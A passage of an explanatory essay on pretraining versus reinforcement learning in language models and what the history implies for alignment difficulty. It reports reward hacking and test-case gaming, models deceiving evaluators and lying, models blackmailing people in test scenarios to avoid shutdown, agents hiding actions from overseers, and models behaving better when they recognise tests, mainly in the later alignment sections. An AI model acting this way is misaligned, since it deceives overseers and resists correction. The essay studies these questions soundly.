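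DeepSeek also tried to copy AlphaZero more closely. It trained a network to judge partial answers and used it to guide a search through possible continuations, as AlphaZero searches through moves. The search often got stuck, because text allows far more continuations than chess allows moves, and the judging network was hard to train. DeepSeek cautions that its failure doesn't show the approach can't work. Still, the most successful method from the agent route didn't transfer easily to language, even when starting from a pretrained model.

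### Does RL teach a model anything new?

A rise from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent could mean that the model gained a new ability, or that it could already solve most of the problems but did so unreliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these possibilities with a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of a model's k answers is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k with k in the hundreds shows which problems the model can solve within a realistic number of attempts.

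They tested several families of models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. In one experiment, they trained a model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 mathematics problems for 450 steps. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Test | Base model, 1 attempt | After RL, 1 attempt | Base model, 256 attempts | After RL, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems used in training | 9.9 | 42.5 | 67.2 | 64.3 |
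| New problems of the same kind | 10.2 | 28.3 | 69.1 | 63.9 |
| MATH500, a separate test | 34.5 | 76.3 | 96.2 | 95.4 |

RL greatly improved the first attempt, but with enough attempts the base model solved slightly more problems. The difference on MATH500 is too small to mean much, since the trained model was a point ahead after 150 steps. The other two rows show a clearer decline. In a separate comparison on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once. The RL-trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

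RL can raise accuracy while reducing coverage. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10 per cent of attempts and another in 2 per cent. Its average accuracy on a single attempt is 6 per cent, but in 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. If RL raises the first rate to 90 per cent and lowers the second to zero, the average rises to 45 per cent, but the model can no longer solve the second problem.

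A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number by bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25, so guessing can't explain much of the result there. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two problems.

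They conclude that the RL methods of the time made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Imitation did add some, since a small model trained on R1's answers beat its base model at every value of k. If this is right, pretraining supplied nearly all the reasoning that RL later brought out, and the case for putting pretraining first looks very strong.

ProRL, a reply from Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA in May 2025, disputes this. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on a wider mixture of tasks, including logic puzzles. On some tasks the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed on every attempt, and the gains tended to be largest where the starting model was weakest. This suggests that earlier experiments had stopped too soon or used too narrow a set of problems. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more RL would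 eventually take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. The dispute continued in June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* contradicted Yue and colleagues in its title.

Some reported gains from RL are also unreliable. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested several RL-trained versions of a small model that had learned by imitating R1. Most showed no meaningful improvement, including one whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 per cent. AIME, a maths exam used as a benchmark, has only 30 questions a year, split between two tests, so a single question changes a model's score for the year by more than three percentage points.

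Part of the disagreement is about what counts as having an ability. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has only a 2.5 per cent chance of solving it in 256, so failing all 256 attempts doesn't show that the ability was absent. At the other extreme, Yue and colleagues note that random tokens would solve any problem given an astronomical number of attempts. For someone who needs an answer and can't check it, a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts is useless, so training that raises its success rate to nine in ten gives it an ability it didn't have before.

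Both sides experimented on models that had already learned from human data. The ProRL model had learned from R1's answers before its RL began, and R1 had learned from the web. So even if RL can add abilities, these experiments tested it only on models that already had some, and can't show how far it would get from scratch.

### Practice problems without people

Another way to reduce the dependence on people is to have the model invent its own problems. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a system in which one model both proposes and solves tasks involving short computer programs. The task may be to work out a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. A computer runs the programs to check that the tasks are valid and to mark the answers. The model gets the most reward for proposing tasks that it solves only occasionally, and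 none for proposing tasks that it always or never solves.

This is close to what Sutskever hoped for from self-play in 2017, and nobody has to write the questions. The paper reports better results in programming and mathematics than comparable models trained with RL on tens of thousands of problems that people had chosen.

But the "zero" in Absolute Zero means only that people supply no practice problems for this last stage. The first line of the published algorithm lists a pretrained language model as a requirement. That model has already learned from text that people wrote, and it also writes the first tasks. A network with random weights would almost never produce a program that ran, so the computer would have almost nothing to mark.

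### Pretrained models on the agents' own ground

Mathematics and programming suit language models because people write so much about both. Agents trained from scratch were supposed to be better at learning an unfamiliar world by acting in it, which is what DeepMind trained AdA to do in XLand. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a benchmark of 135 small games that tests this ability. Each game is played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, and has to work out the rules and the goal. The designers excluded letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to avoid resemblances to existing games. They kept only games that at least two of ten people could finish on the first try.

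The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If h is the human figure for a level and a is the AI system's, the system receives about

(h / a)²

for completing it. A system that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. A low score can therefore come from slow exploration as well as from failure.

A small agent did best at first, winning a preview contest in the summer of 2025 with a score of 12.58 per cent. It was a four-layer network with no language model, and it used RL to predict which actions would change the screen. But the contest's hidden set had only three games, and *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) calculates that an entry could take up to 96,000 steps in one of them. The foundation says that the top two entries tried as many actions as they could in the hope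 of finding a winning combination. Tests on the full benchmark stop a player after five times as many actions as a human takes, so the contest score can't be compared with later ones.

When the full benchmark came out in March 2026, the best language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September on the standard harness, the software that passes each screen to the model and carries its notes forward. It scored 99.9 per cent on a harness that used OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves.

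TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports compared the 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of OpenAI's previous model, which had used the standard harness. The fair comparison is with 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large rise. With OpenAI's harness and its highest reasoning setting, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. The games contain no text, but Astra, which was first trained on text, wrote notes in its own compact shorthand to record the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and the moves it planned.

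The result weakens the idea that pretrained models can only repeat what people have written. But ARC Prize points out that the games, unlike most of the real world, are predictable and have fixed goals, and it does not claim that Astra is a general AI. It is also unclear how much practice Astra had on similar games. The foundation believes that developers' training had covered its earlier puzzles thoroughly, by accident or on purpose. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the correct colour code for those puzzles without being told what the numbers meant. The foundation made the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games unlike the public ones to discourage this, but a company can still build thousands of small games for a model to practise on.

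If OpenAI did that, Astra's score is partly a success for the old idea of training an agent in many varied worlds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to investment in pretraining, RL and alignment but doesn't say how much each contributed. Pretraining alone was not enough, since *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in March 2026 base models still did poorly even on the foundation's first set of puzzles, from 2019.

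### Was human text the only possible start?

These results support the claim that pretraining had to come first. RL improves a system quickly once the system can understand a task and sometimes succeed at it, and by 2020 text prediction had produced systems that could do this across many subjects. Agents trained from scratch had no comparable ability outside the simulated worlds they were trained in.

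The comparison is still somewhat unfair to agents, because after GPT-3 laboratories had every reason to begin their largest RL runs from pretrained models.

R1-Zero and Astra show that pretraining followed by RL works, but not that every other sequence fails, which they would have to show to prove that pretraining had to come first. RL needs a reasonable chance of success at each stage. Human text is one source of that chance, and self-play was another for AlphaGo Zero.

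An agent could also reach a hard task through easier ones, as when a designer rewards each correct letter of a surname typed into a web form. But somebody has to find the steps, and for most office work the early ones would include learning to read. Formal subjects such as programming may be easier, because a computer can run a program even if the network that wrote it has never read a human sentence. A laboratory could start a randomly initialized network on a tiny programming language and make the tasks harder as it improved. Success would show that RL can build some reasoning without human data, though the network would still be far from broadly capable.

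Yue and colleagues think that RL from scratch would be nearly impossible in language because there are so many possible outputs, but they offer this as an explanation of their results and did not test it. They also think that pretraining can limit a model. Answers unlike anything in the pretraining text are usually nonsense and earn no reward, so RL keeps the model close to the kinds of reasoning it began with. AlphaGo Zero had no such starting point, and it became stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had learned from people. If the same ever happened outside games, an agent trained from scratch could be developed later than pretrained systems and still surpass them. Silver's investors are funding work on that possibility.

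## What follows for how hard alignment is?

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. The history of the two routes matters here only if the choice of route affects how hard alignment is, and if that effect lasts as systems become more capable.

### What language models know from the start

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued that the route makes a large difference. On 5 December 2022, he published "Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach" on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. His first reason for optimism, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism*, was the direction AI had taken. A few years earlier, he wrote, the path to general AI had looked like training RL agents from scratch in a wide range of games. Those agents would have maximised simple scores, such as survival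 or wins, and wouldn't have known much about human values. Aligning them would have taken a lot of effort, including building an objective that matched what people want.

Language models, by contrast, come "preloaded" with knowledge of what people care about, as Leike put it in the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). They also understand ordinary language, so developers can tell them what to do. In an interview with 80,000 Hours the same year, he compared language models with agents trained in something like Universe, OpenAI's collection of games and other software, which might have become very smart without a deep understanding of language or morality. OpenAI's plan was to align a system roughly as good as human researchers and have it work out how to align its successors. By the time of the interview, Leike put the chance that some version of this plan would align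 superintelligence at 85 per cent, up from about 60 per cent a year before.

The early results encouraged him. OpenAI used human feedback to train language models to follow instructions. On customers' tasks, human raters judged the output of one such model to be better than that of a model 100 times larger without this training. The smaller model also followed instructions in other languages, although nearly all its feedback data was in English.

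Some of this success would have been possible with agents too. Leike had helped develop the same feedback method on Atari games, where in many cases it did almost as well as training on the game's own score. So the developers of game-playing agents could have used feedback instead of scores, but they would have needed many comparisons to show an agent what they wanted, because it couldn't understand a request.

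Leike also separates knowing what people want from acting on it. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, objected that nobody has written down how a superintelligence should behave, so a model can't have read it. Leike replied that a capable model could still predict what people would think of a situation, and that the hard part is getting it to act accordingly. He compared the danger to a very competent sociopath who knows exactly what people want and decides not to do it. ChatGPT already showed a milder version of this gap when it refused to help with a crime but helped anyway if the user asked it to play a role. Leike said he didn't know why following instructions carried over to new settings so much better than refusing did.

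This narrows the advantage of language models. An agent trained from scratch that could run a business would also have learned what people want, because it would have to deal with them. A language model has this knowledge much earlier, while it is still weak enough for its developers to test and retrain, and in a form they can use in training.

### Byrnes's case that the advantage comes from imitation

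Steven Byrnes, who has worked for years on aligning RL agents, agrees that today's language models are mostly nice but expects this to change. In *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), he asks where an AI system gets its abilities. Pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. If the next letter in a text is "a", the model learns to output "a" there. People who write something kind usually aren't preparing to betray the reader, so a model that copies their writing mostly copies ordinary kindness.

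An RL agent learns from people differently. If it sees Ahmed queue for ice cream, it learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but it will join the queue only if it already wants some. In the same way, it can learn everything about what people value without coming to value any of it, because its own goals come from its reward.

Byrnes illustrates the difference with a partly invented example. A network's chance of producing the correct proof of a hard theorem might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1 per cent after pretraining, 1 per cent after RL from human feedback and 30 per cent after RL with checkable rewards. We can express the two main gains in bits:

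log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻⁵⁰) ≈ 156 bits from pretraining

log₂(0.30 / 0.001) ≈ 8 bits from both kinds of RL

On these figures, pretraining accounts for about 95 per cent of the improvement. Byrnes repeated the argument in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), but a commenter there pointed out that most of what pretraining supplies is facts, such as which pastry a certain bakery is known for, which have almost nothing to do with alignment. A system's goals may take very few bits to specify, so 8 bits of RL could be enough to change them. Byrnes agreed with much of this, but noted that pretraining also supplies goals. A base model that continues "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat has picked up something like a goal from human text, and will act on it once it has tools.

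Imitation doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Byrnes says Microsoft used no RL to train its 2023 Bing chatbot, which made death threats. He calls it badly misaligned, but in a recognisably human way.

His worry is about RL that rewards success by any available means. Programmers have to write the reward as code, and an agent may find a way to score highly that they never intended, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming. The literature on agents is full of examples. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (Byrnes, 2026) recounts one in which a program learned to play five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. It asked for moves so far away that its opponent crashed, and won by default. (Its designer had used an evolutionary algorithm, but an RL agent can exploit a score in the same way.)

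Byrnes applies this to Silver and Sutton's proposal to build rewards from real measurements. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025), he imagines a user who asks an agent to improve their fitness, with a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The agent could raise its reward by strapping the step counter to a paint shaker. Silver and Sutton would let users correct the reward by saying how satisfied they are. Byrnes accepts that such corrections work now, but argues that an agent good enough at planning will foresee them, treat them as an obstacle and hide what it is doing.

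A correct reward might not be enough to align an agent. When an agent plans, it relies on its learned forecast of future reward, and that forecast can be wrong in situations unlike its training. Byrnes gives the example of a person who avoids an addictive drug because of their learned sense of what is good, even though the brain's reward system would respond strongly to the drug. This mismatch is fortunate for the person, but a similar one could lead an AI system to pursue something other than what its designer meant the reward to teach.

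### Does the argument reach language models?

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that the old alignment problem will return in the long run, in either of two cases. If language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, Byrnes thinks they will never go far beyond human knowledge, so someone will eventually reach superintelligence with RL agents of another kind. If developers do find a way to take language models that far, he expects them to do it by making the models choose actions for their consequences, as RL agents do.

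A commenter on the post replied that RL applied to an imitator of people might produce a system that pursues long-term goals that are still human-like. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of AI systems are sealed in a simulated world for thousands of years and invent new sciences, as people have done. Something has to select which new ideas they keep. He argues that this selection would shape the systems more and more over time, and the influence of human text would fade.

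The dispute is about how fast it fades. Byrnes has no estimate, and his answer depends on training that runs far longer than any so far. His conclusion is milder than his titles suggest. He calls RL "terrifying" rather than certain to be fatal. He thinks a solution probably exists because human brains also learn by RL, with innate rewards that make most people care about others. Nobody yet knows how to write such rewards for a machine.

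### Reward hacking in language models

A partial test of this dispute began after 2024, when companies greatly increased RL on language models. Leike, by then at Anthropic, described the results in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026). The early models with a lot of RL behaved much as Byrnes would predict. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was prone to hacking test cases, getting programs past their tests without solving the problem. OpenAI's o1 deceived evaluators at high rates, and o3 lied a lot. Most such models would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Leike was nervous enough in early 2025 to write an internal memo about this behavior.

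He says that the memo aged badly. Anthropic measures alignment by having one AI system try to provoke bad behaviour from a model while another judges the result. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models from that May, and Opus 4.5 was better still in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5. To stop the blackmail, Anthropic added examples of good behaviour, RL tasks and artificial data for training the reward model. From Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the blackmail rate was essentially zero.

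Leike was assessing his own company's products, using a measure he calls very imperfect. A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. Anthropic found training data that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests, and after Anthropic removed it, the final model was less aware of tests and better behaved. That is reassuring about Opus 4.5, though Leike couldn't speak for other companies' models.

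RL kept growing through 2025 while measured misbehaviour fell. This counts against a simple version of Byrnes's view, in which every increase in RL makes a model less trustworthy. But in a comment on his reply to Silver and Sutton, Byrnes had already called o3's dishonesty a minor flaw in its training that companies would soon fix without new ideas. He was worried about systems in which RL plays a much larger part. The improvement in 2025 therefore fits both men's views. Later in 2026, Byrnes wrote that ruthless goal-seeking had become common in language models, though he gave no measurements.

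The evidence also doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to pretraining. A few examples of good behaviour may work because the model already understands what they are examples of. Yue and colleagues' finding that RL mostly makes existing abilities more reliable is consistent with this. But there is no equally capable agent trained from scratch on which to try the same treatment. A more practical test would apply the same RL to models pretrained on different text and compare how often they cheat. Leike adds that simple changes to training could just as easily produce a malicious Claude, so the safety of a model that is easy to steer depends on who trains it.

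One benefit of pretraining, readable reasoning, may depend on how much of the total computing goes to pretraining. Developers use transformers partly because they make pretraining fast, and this design also makes a model write out long reasoning as text. A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 post argued that as RL takes a larger share of computing, developers will have less reason to keep designs that reason in words. Readable reasoning can be misleading, but losing it would remove one way to catch reward hacking.

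Leike says alignment remains unsolved for systems whose work people can't understand. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that parts of the problem are proving easier than people feared, but the hardest part is untouched. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* notes that much of people's trust in current models comes from what those models can't do. That trust will shrink as the models improve, even if their behaviour stays the same.

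### If the route was inevitable, and if it was not

Suppose Leike is right that starting from human text makes a system easier to align. If the turn to text was close to inevitable, the field was always likely to face this easier problem first. In that case, alignment was easier all along than it looked to forecasters who pictured game-playing agents, because they missed the helpful properties of language models.

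If the turn to language models was contingent, the difficulty of alignment depended partly on research choices, and it could have been greater. A few different decisions might have produced capable agents that knew little about people. But other choices might have led to systems that were easier to align than language models.

Each of these inferences needs a particular claim about the history, as well as a claim about alignment.

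| Inference | Historical claim it needs | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters overestimated the difficulty of aligning the first broadly capable systems | The order claim | Starting from human text makes alignment easier |
| They overestimated it for later systems too | The necessity claim | Later RL doesn't undo the advantage |
| Alignment could easily have been harder | The order claim is false, or true only by luck | Agents trained from scratch are harder to align |
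| Researchers were bound to have large language models to study by the early 2020s | The arrival claim | Nothing further |

The arrival claim matters least to how hard alignment is. If nobody had built a large text predictor until 2035, and reinforcement-learning agents had still been far behind, the first general systems would have had the same helpful start from text prediction. Researchers would have had longer to prepare, but with cheaper computing they might have had less time to work with weak models before strong ones arrived.

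Even if the necessity claim is true, it doesn't guarantee a lasting advantage, because Byrnes's objection is about what happens after the start. The claim also doesn't require text. A robot pretrained on video of people cooking would satisfy it, but might learn much less about morality than a model trained on philosophy.

Not every pessimist made the mistake Leike describes. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra imagined one large model trained with human feedback on tasks such as programming, writing novels and playing games. That is much closer to today's systems than an agent trained on Dota, and Cotra still thought it would probably lead to an AI takeover unless developers took specific precautions. The language-model route removes the worry that AI systems won't know what people want, but not Cotra's worry about what feedback teaches them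 to do.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little contingency settles. Let the chance of a serious alignment failure be 10 per cent for systems that start from text and 40 per cent for agents trained from scratch. In 2016 a forecaster who gave agents a 70 per cent chance of coming first would have put the overall risk from the first general systems at

0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 10 = 31 per cent

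Given that text came first, the risk from the systems people actually built is 10 per cent, whether text was certain to win or had only an even chance. Those odds do affect what the forecaster should have said in 2016 and what happened in other possible histories.

The future is a separate matter. If there is an even chance that later systems will resemble the old agents, because laboratories start from scratch again or because RL overwhelms the pretrained start, their risk is

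0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25 per cent

Whether the language-model route was inevitable has some bearing on that even chance, since a field that could have taken another route may still be able to switch to it. But we can't derive the 10 or the 40 per cent from the answer. Two people can agree about why the field turned to text while one puts both figures at 1 per cent and the other puts both at 90.
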